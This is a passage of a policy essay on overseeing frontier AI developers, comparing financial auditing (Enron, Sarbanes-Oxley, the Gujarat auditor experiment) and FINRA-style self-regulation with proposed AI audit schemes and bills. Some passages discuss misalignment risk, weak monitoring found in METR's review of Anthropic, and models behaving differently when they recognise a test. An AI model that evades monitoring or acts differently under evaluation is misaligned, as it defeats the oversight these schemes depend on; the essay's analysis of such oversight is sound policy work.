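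Two rulings from 2024 by the federal appeals court that covers California bear more directly on AI. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not require websites to write reports on how their services might harm children. It made no difference that the reports would go to the state rather than the public, which suggests that confidentiality alone would not protect a registry like Hadfield's. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California later agreed not to enforce those parts.

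A developer could argue that a frontier AI framework resembles these reports, because a company that must publish one has to give its opinion on a disputed danger. California could answer that the framework describes the company's own product and procedures, that the company chooses its own thresholds, and that the state has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in supervising online arguments. Both arguments are reasonable, and the earlier cases do not settle which would win.

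Most litigation over AI laws so far has concerned other statutes. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law forced it to speak and to give away its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The next month xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, again partly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May.

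The federal government has encouraged such challenges. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump threatened to sue states with "onerous" AI laws, as Davis Polk describes. He also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law three months later, after making it more like California's.

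Legislators can lower the legal risk by asking for plain facts, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the result of a named test. A company would struggle to argue that a test score is an opinion. But to require a score, a state would first have to choose the test, and developers and regulators have not agreed on one for most catastrophic risks.

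## Independent audits and who pays the auditor

When Congress was writing the Securities Act of 1933, it had to decide who would check the accounts that companies gave to investors. Some senators wanted government auditors. Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of accountants, argued for private firms, and Congress agreed. During the hearings, Senator Alben Barkley asked Carter who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. For most of the next 70 years, accountants largely wrote their own auditing standards and reviewed one another's work, under light supervision from the SEC.

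### What a financial auditor does

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow a common standard, which in the United States is generally accepted accounting principles. These rules specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. The auditor does not judge whether the sale was a good idea.

A large company records millions of transactions, so auditors work from samples. They decide where a mistake would matter most and test the company's own controls there. They count goods in warehouses, trace recorded sales back to contracts and payments, and ask banks to confirm balances directly. A fairly small random sample can reveal a common error. If 5% of a company's invoices are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen invoices are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. Sampling works partly because an invoice stays the same whether or not anyone examines it.

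At the end of the audit, the auditor signs an opinion. A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor who objects to part of the accounts, or could not get enough evidence, must say so in one of a few standard forms that investors recognise. Investors can sue the auditor over false accounts under much the same rules that apply to the company's directors.

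### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Enron, a Texas energy trader, showed how badly this arrangement can fail. It was the seventh-largest company in the United States by reported revenue, and Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, gave it clean opinions year after year. Enron had moved debts and failing investments into partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep them out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating several years' profits by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

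In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They had doubts about its accounting but noted that its fees might grow to $100 million a year, and they kept it. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from any role in the audit.

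The fees may help explain Andersen's failings as Enron's auditor, although Enron also hid information from the firm. They also show why limiting an audit firm's dependence on any one client may not help much. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived losing it, but the Houston partners who handled the account had far more at stake.

The risk of collapse did not deter Andersen either. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 employees.

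### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the audit regulator

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, disclosed an even larger fraud. The act moved the choice of auditor from a listed company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, and requires auditors to keep their working papers.

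The company still pays its auditor, and it has to change audit partners but not audit firms. In 2011 the new audit regulator suggested requiring companies to change firms, but it dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted to forbid it. The European Union does require large listed companies to change firms, generally after ten years.

That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that Congress created in the 2002 act. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, punishes violations and inspects past audits. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. In 2024 its inspectors found that the auditor had signed without enough evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed. The figure was about 20% for the four largest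 firms. These rates overstate the general problem, because the board picks risky audits to review and an audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer.

Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Several foreign governments used to keep the board's inspectors out, although firms in those countries audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in its controls.

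Inspections work only if auditors cannot predict them. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, another of the big firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. KPMG then went back over its files for some of those audits. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this.

The PCAOB's position is not secure. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its duties to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate because it broke the rules for budget bills. In early 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members, and the board's budget for the year was about 9% smaller than the previous year's. The board remains the usual model for people who want a regulator to supervise AI auditors.

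### Random auditors in Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley changed so many things at once, for every listed company, that nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence about auditors' incentives. Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent the results to the state pollution regulator.

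Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). (Greenstone also worked on the study of the 1964 securities law.) With the regulator's help, they divided 473 factories at random into two groups and followed them for two years. In one group nothing changed. In the other, the researchers made several changes together:

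- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories to repeat some of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully only at the factories where the rules had changed, so the difference came from the incentives and not from a more honest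 set of auditors.

The factories' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to make a median factory cleaner than 58% of factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement mattered most. Conditions were also favourable, since the law set a numerical limit on dust in smoke, any competent technician could repeat the measurement, and the regulator had the power to act on the result.

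### Compliance, adequacy and safety

The first issue for AI audits is what the auditor is supposed to find out. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. In a compliance audit, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the test and held back any model that scored too high. In an adequacy audit, the auditor would assess whether the test is a good one and the level is low enough. In a safety audit, the auditor would assess whether a particular model is likely to cause a disaster.

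A developer can follow a poor framework perfectly, or follow a good one and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed something. Financial auditors mostly check compliance, but against standards that the company did not write.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats compliance as a technical question that government could eventually delegate to private verifiers. Judging adequacy involves deciding how much risk the public should bear, so the blueprint reserves that judgment for government. The blueprint also combines model testing with inspection of the developer's records and practices. Testing may show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without any response from the developer, while inspection may show that the developer never ran a promised test.

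### What METR could and could not establish

The most informative outside review so far covered much more than compliance. METR, the AI testing organisation, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

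METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. The conclusion may therefore not hold for later models, since each new model is more capable than the last. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

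The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

More access would not have solved everything, because METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that a reviewer passes 95% of safe models. If the reviewer also passes 60% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 14%. If the reviewer passes just 5% of them, a pass lowers it to about 1%. Nobody yet knows the corresponding figures for reviews like METR's. Financial auditors, by contrast, have caught and missed enough frauds to have some idea of what their procedures can detect.

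METR has had a policy of refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it did not have Andersen's most obvious conflict of interest. It still depended on Anthropic for access. Regardless of who pays its staff, a reviewer may worry that a company won't invite it back if it publishes harsh findings.

### The White House deadline for hiring auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. In September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Their representatives agreed the dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for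 finishing their work.

The scope of the audits is also uncertain. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for auditors to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That is a compliance audit of controls the company has designed for itself. But according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the December statement says that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds much harder.

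The order of the deadlines is also odd. By the end of December the companies must hire auditors, set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for their technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This could be useful if an auditor helped to make the standards checkable, but an auditor who helps to design a system should not then judge it. Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from designing a client's financial information systems for the same reason.

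One part of the accord resembles Sarbanes-Oxley. Each company is to have an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies aim to hold a first meeting of these committees by the end of January. But the accord does not give the committee the power to choose the auditor, which was the central part of the 2002 reform.

The scheme has the same weaknesses as the original audits in Gujarat. Each company can choose its own auditor, agree the fee and replace an auditor it dislikes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Nobody will repeat a sample of the tests. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on best practices. Those meetings might produce a shared testing method, but the regulated companies would have written it.

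### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois will be the first state to make audits of frontier developers compulsory. *United States*, a law-firm overview by Tam, describes the duty as an annual independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028. Such an audit is worth having because it makes the promises in a published framework harder to break unnoticed, but it also strengthens a developer's incentive to promise little. Requiring independence does not by itself supply what Gujarat added, since auditors there were already legally independent before the change.

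The FRONTIER Act in Congress would go further, at least for the richest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its requirements increase with a developer's size. The first threshold is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It applies even to a company that has only begun to train such a model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The source for the higher thresholds in the table is PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, and the source for the audit duties is amuse on X, a conservative newsletter critical of the bill.

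| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Annual compliance audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier of whether the framework is adequate |

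The verifier would have to judge whether following the framework would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company uses its models internally. The Commerce Department would license verifiers, set their qualifications and write rules on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

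On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws remain in force. The full text was not yet public by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision keeps the private verifiers and, as Hashim and colleagues observe, still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

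Licensing would correct one of the weaknesses seen in Gujarat, because a verifier that could lose its licence for careless work would have a reason to give a client unfavourable results. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed AI verifiers, argues that competition among them would also improve testing methods faster than a statute could. OpenAI supports the bill's third-party audits, but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

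But under the July text the developer would still hire the verifier. Verifiers may compete for a handful of rich clients by being lenient, and a regulator may hesitate to take a step as drastic as revoking a licence when there are few replacements. PolicyRisk's summary adds that lawsuits, investors' main weapon against bad auditors, would be largely unavailable, because the bill would protect verifiers from most suits unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter the business, since a single missed catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier, but it also removes a reason to be careful.

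*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to legislators in the autumn would let evaluators certify themselves rather than require them to be licensed. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", which is close to what the researchers found in Gujarat. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

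Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act has another gap, because oversight begins too late without records made at the time of each decision and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives once a year can examine only what the company has kept. Financial auditors can also get evidence from banks and customers, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence about an unreleased AI model.

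### A shortage of verifiers

All these schemes need people who can do the work. ARI's blueprint says that no healthy market of verifiers exists and that it is unclear whether one will develop. It lists five areas of risk that examiners would have to cover: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. If two examiners assessed each area at each of about five frontier developers, every cycle would require about 50 examinations. People who can do this work can usually earn more at the companies they would be examining.

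The newsletter amuse on X compares the likely result to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so a shortage of inspectors stops construction as surely as a ban. It also warns that big companies would keep the few good verifiers on retainer while small rivals waited. The July bill largely avoids that second problem, because only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed verifier. The shortage itself is a real problem, particularly if a government later made a verifier's approval a condition of release, as the MONITOR Act would. The newsletter sensibly proposes publishing waiting times, requiring written reasons for a refusal, and letting a developer take valid test results from one verifier to another.

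A small market also makes independence harder to protect. If a verifier had five equal clients, each would provide 20% of its revenue, a far larger share than Andersen got from Enron. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from developers or sell them other services. A group of evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw. Bans on staff moving between verifiers and developers would also help, but they would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are made.

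The shortage of experts is the best argument for using government examiners at the start. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who helps lead the House's work on AI, wants mandatory government review and has said that private audits alone are not enough. The draft SAFE AI Act also relies on government evaluators. But the government would have to hire from the same small pool of experts, and it usually pays less than private employers.

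### No agreed standard to audit against

The lack of a standard is a more basic problem than the shortage of verifiers. More verifiers can be trained with more money, but even a large and honest profession could not judge whether a developer had kept catastrophic risk "acceptable" until somebody defined the term. The July bill leaves the definition largely to the verifiers' judgement. Two competent verifiers could examine the same model and disagree, and a regulator could not easily tell whether they honestly disagreed or one was favouring a client.

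This limits how much of the Gujarat scheme would transfer. Repeat measurements caught dishonest auditors there because pollution can be measured objectively. A second AI evaluator can likewise repeat parts of an audit, such as rerunning a hacking test under the same conditions, checking whether the developer completed the tests it promised, or counting how many employees could copy a model's weights. But it cannot determine by measurement whether a model would resist human control. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

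Standard tests would make audits easier to repeat, but they would give developers something to train for. Dave and colleagues studied this with a computer simulation of AI companies, evaluators, customers and regulators. In the simulation, keeping test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real companies. It still gives an audit regulator reason to check what a secret test rewards before relying on it.

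*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that called for research on auditability, proposes that auditors state how much confidence a review can support, using a scale of levels. These range from audits limited in time and access to continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, readers would know how much to rely on a review, which they cannot now learn from the bare statement that an outside auditor has reviewed a model. The higher levels depend partly on techniques that do not yet exist, including ways to check a model without exposing the company's secrets.

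### Verifiers assigned by the government

ARI's blueprint comes closest to applying the Gujarat findings to AI. At first, government examiners would do all the verification. Once officials certified that an area of risk had enough competent verifiers, each developer would hire an accredited verifier for that area, and government examiners would continue to check the same things. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to work alongside the one the developer chose.

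Developers would pay for these examinations through a fund that the regulator runs. The regulator would cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer, rotate verifiers and examiners periodically, and inspect the verifiers' work as the PCAOB inspects auditors. A marked difference between two verifiers' findings would lead to a review. Verifiers would lose their protection from lawsuits as the public came to depend on their work.

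| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Technicians who repeat a random sample of readings |
| Listed companies in the US | Independent directors | The company | The PCAOB |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | The developer | The Commerce Department, mainly through licensing |
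| ARI blueprint, last phase | The developer chooses one and the government another | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | Government examiners |

The second verifier is a clever addition because a lenient verifier would know that someone it had not chosen was examining the same company, much as Gujarat's auditors knew that a technician might visit after them. The revenue cap would be harder to apply. With five developers of equal size, a verifier that worked for all of them would exceed any cap below 20%, unless it also had clients that were not frontier developers. The blueprint allows for this by adjusting the cap to the size of the market.

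Assigning verifiers also has drawbacks. A verifier needs time to understand a developer's systems, and frequent changes would waste some of that knowledge and give more people access to valuable secrets. With only two or three accredited verifiers, the assigned one might soon be the one the developer would have picked, or one that hoped to be picked next year. Gujarat had enough audit firms to avoid this problem.

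Paying auditors centrally and repeating some of their tests requires fewer verifiers than assigning auditors to developers. A state or federal agency could collect the fees for the audits that Illinois will require, pay the auditors, and have CAISI, the federal testing centre, rerun a few randomly chosen tests after each audit. Developers would have little basis to object that the agency was dictating how they build their models, since the reruns would only repeat measurements they had promised in their own frameworks.

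## Supervised self-regulation: the FINRA model

An auditor can check whether a company has met a standard, but someone must write the standard, and someone must punish those who break it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, does much of both for American brokers, the firms that trade securities for customers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which means that it writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the SEC. In 2026 several influential people, some of them heads of AI companies, proposed a FINRA for AI.

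### How FINRA works

With few exceptions, a firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must join FINRA, and there is no rival body it could join instead. According to Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Its board has 22 governors, including 10 from the industry and 12 from outside it.

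FINRA sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide, but it can extend this to as many as 240. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

FINRA's rulebook is detailed. Salespeople must pass an examination. A brokerage firm must inspect its main supervisory offices every year and may not buy shares for itself in most initial public offerings. A company may sell its own shares as long as its disclosure is honest, but a broker also needs a reasonable basis for recommending them to a customer. The claim that infrastructure governed the securities industry therefore fits the companies that issue shares much better than the brokers that sell them.

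FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate possible violations. Most cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties range from a fine to expulsion, which in practice closes the business. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC suspends a fine but not an expulsion.

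FINRA also runs infrastructure, including a system that reports corporate bond prices. Corporate bonds trade mostly between dealers, and before July 2002 investors could not easily find out what others had just paid. FINRA's predecessor then began to collect the price of each trade and publish many of them. Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman (2006) found that large investors' trading costs fell by about half for bonds in the new system and by about 20% for bonds outside it. Costs outside the system may have fallen because investors used the published prices to judge similar bonds, or because costs were falling anyway. Even in the second case, publication made a large difference without requiring anyone to trade at a particular price.

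### From reserve power to prior approval

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to intervene. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association later became FINRA. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said that government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as the Cato Institute notes in its critique of plans for an AI FINRA.

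The exchanges used this freedom partly for their members' benefit. The New York Stock Exchange had fixed its members' commissions since 1792 and until 1968 gave no discount for large orders, so a pension fund buying 10,000 shares paid a hundred times as much commission as somebody buying 100. The exchanges were also slow to act when trading grew so fast in the late 1960s that brokers could not keep up with the paperwork. In 1968 the exchanges closed on Wednesdays for months to let brokers catch up, and more than a hundred firms later failed or merged.

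In 1975 the SEC abolished fixed commissions, and Congress rewrote the law to require the SEC's approval for most changes to SROs' rules. The SEC could also add or delete rules itself and review a wider range of the punishments SROs imposed. A broker outside the exchanges could still choose direct regulation by the SEC until 1983, when Congress made SRO membership compulsory.

Cato describes this as a gradual federalisation of self-regulation and expects the same to happen to an AI SRO. The prediction is reasonable, but the change was not necessarily a failure. Congress took power from private bodies that had used it to keep prices high, and the SEC still leaves most broker inspections to FINRA.

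### How much supervision the Constitution requires

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help to regulate others only if it is subordinate to a public one. Congress therefore could not have given FINRA its powers without public supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which producers proposed minimum prices, because a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

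Courts disagree about how subordinate a private regulator must be to the government agency that supervises it. In 2020 Congress set up the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck this down in November 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the next month. In July 2024 the same court accepted the revised rule-making system but rejected the enforcement system, because the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St Louis upheld the revised law. The Supreme Court declined to review the Cincinnati decision in June 2024, leaving it in place. On 30 June 2025 it set aside the New Orleans and St Louis judgments and told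 both courts to reconsider.

Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, challenged FINRA over the same problem. A FINRA panel had ordered it to stop certain practices, and FINRA later accused it of breaking that order thousands of times and sought to expel it through an expedited procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion might have put Alpine out of business before that review, so a later victory would have been worth little. The court allowed FINRA to continue its hearing but did not finally decide whether FINRA is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

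The Supreme Court gave its own guidance later that month in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies pay fees that subsidise service for rural areas, schools and poor households. Each quarter a private company estimates how much money the programme needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the fee. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three, reasoning that the company only advises and the FCC makes the decision. The FCC's rules treat an estimate as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days, so public supervision does not have to be slow.

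But a quarterly estimate does not penalize anyone, whereas an AI SRO could reduce risk only if it could bind developers who disagree with it. The more its decisions can harm a developer, the stronger the case for a public agency to review them first. An AI SRO would be useful largely because it could act faster than an agency, but this review takes time and needs experts, both of which the SRO was supposed to save. If the SEC's 240-day limit applied to a new AI testing rule, developers might release two generations of models before the rule took effect.

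The dilemma is much less serious for some functions than for others. An SRO could replace an outdated test overnight if its supervisor could reverse the change later. Blocking a model's release looks more like expelling a broker, because it may cost the developer billions of dollars. Congress could give a public agency the power to order an emergency halt and let the SRO recommend one.

Close supervision creates a second legal risk. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB, the audit regulator, as part of the government and struck down the rules that protected its members from dismissal. The SEC appoints those members, whereas FINRA's governors are chosen through a private process. If the government chose an AI SRO's board, courts might treat it the same way, and the board would then lose the political independence that some supporters of the model most want.

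### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed an SRO for AI in an April article. Google's June white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), links to that article and calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July and told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. Thomas then set out a fuller design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which the table compares with Google's and Hassabis's proposals.

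| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for US developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations; the supervising agency updates the test | Developers of frontier models; 10²⁶ operations at first, then a test of capabilities | Developers whose models reach set scores on benchmarks that the body chooses |
| Board | Independent majority of two or three seats; members elect the industry's governors | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
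| Funding | A levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Enforcement | The SRO examines developers and imposes lighter penalties; the agency can also act directly | Yearly outside audits, first of procedures and later of substance | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Foreign models | Must comply, but their developers get no vote | Reciprocal recognition between countries | Same rules whatever the country of origin |

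Thomas gives most thought to who controls the body. The April design gave each company a board seat and relied on fees paid by the developers. In the July version, the companies would elect a smaller number of governors, and the money would come from a levy on computing power, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry's governors and the sitting independent ones. If the SRO failed to write a rule by a deadline, the agency could write its own, which gives the industry a reason not to stall.

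Thomas would also apply the tests to models that a developer uses only internally. Google's proposal is much gentler. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, let the company respond to problems before finalising their report, and send it to the FARO in confidence. Auditors limited to those documents might well miss what METR found in Anthropic's unpublished material. Google also cites the American Medical Association as an example of a supervised body with binding rules, but doctors need not join it, and state boards decide who may practise.

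The proposals would all cover foreign models, but their enforcement is weakest there. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering a foreign model that has not passed, and would let businesses run an open-weight model only if it is on a government registry. These rules would cover most business use, but individuals could still download the weights. Kahn (2026) observes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the rules would also not affect a model that a foreign government builds for its own use.

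Not every laboratory wanted an SRO. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but insisted on a clear path to compulsory rules and called for independent audits.

### What happened to the White House plan

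In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). According to the story, developers had complained about June's improvised restrictions, and both they and Wall Street firms would help set safety standards. It was unclear how the body would be funded, which tests it would use, or what role the SEC would play. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, but it has no staff who can judge whether a model could help someone make a virus.

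Officials drafted an executive order to create the body, but work on it had stopped by 28 August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess (2026), *US still pinning down AI approach*. A September Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, attributed this to objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who had each spoken to President Trump. They worried about who would sit on the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up. In July, Musk had publicly called Hassabis's proposal a good starting point.

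On 29 September the companies signed the White House accord instead. It has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In early December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described it as voluntary. The accord lacks the compulsory membership, binding rules and public supervisor that distinguish FINRA from a trade association.

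An executive order could not have provided all of these. Thomas thinks a president could use the Defense Production Act to let developers form a voluntary body without breaking antitrust law, and then buy AI only from companies that follow its standards. Making every developer join would still require an act of Congress.

A supervisor would also need far more capacity than the government has. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, the federal testing centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the centre's whole budget would pay for about ten.

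### Several specialised bodies

The Cato Institute would divide oversight among several private bodies. One for cybersecurity would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, one for biological risks would answer to the health department, and Congress could add others. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set the minimum that every body must test. The private bodies would write standards, run tests and carry out audits. A federal agency could fine a developer or keep its model off the market, but a private body could do so only if an agency promptly reviewed its decision.

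This division of powers deals with the constitutional problem better than a single SRO does, because it gives the most dangerous powers to public officials from the start. It would also let a private body update its tests continuously and give a model with a small defect a provisional certificate, while a decision to block a release would go through a full procedure with fixed deadlines.

The division by subject suits general-purpose models less well. The same model can write malicious software and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer would need approval from several bodies and would have to wait for the slowest before releasing it. Loss of control, the danger that a model will act against its developer's wishes, does not clearly fall under any existing department. Cato leaves such questions to CAISI, which is currently the weakest part of the system.

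### Buying regulation from competing regulators

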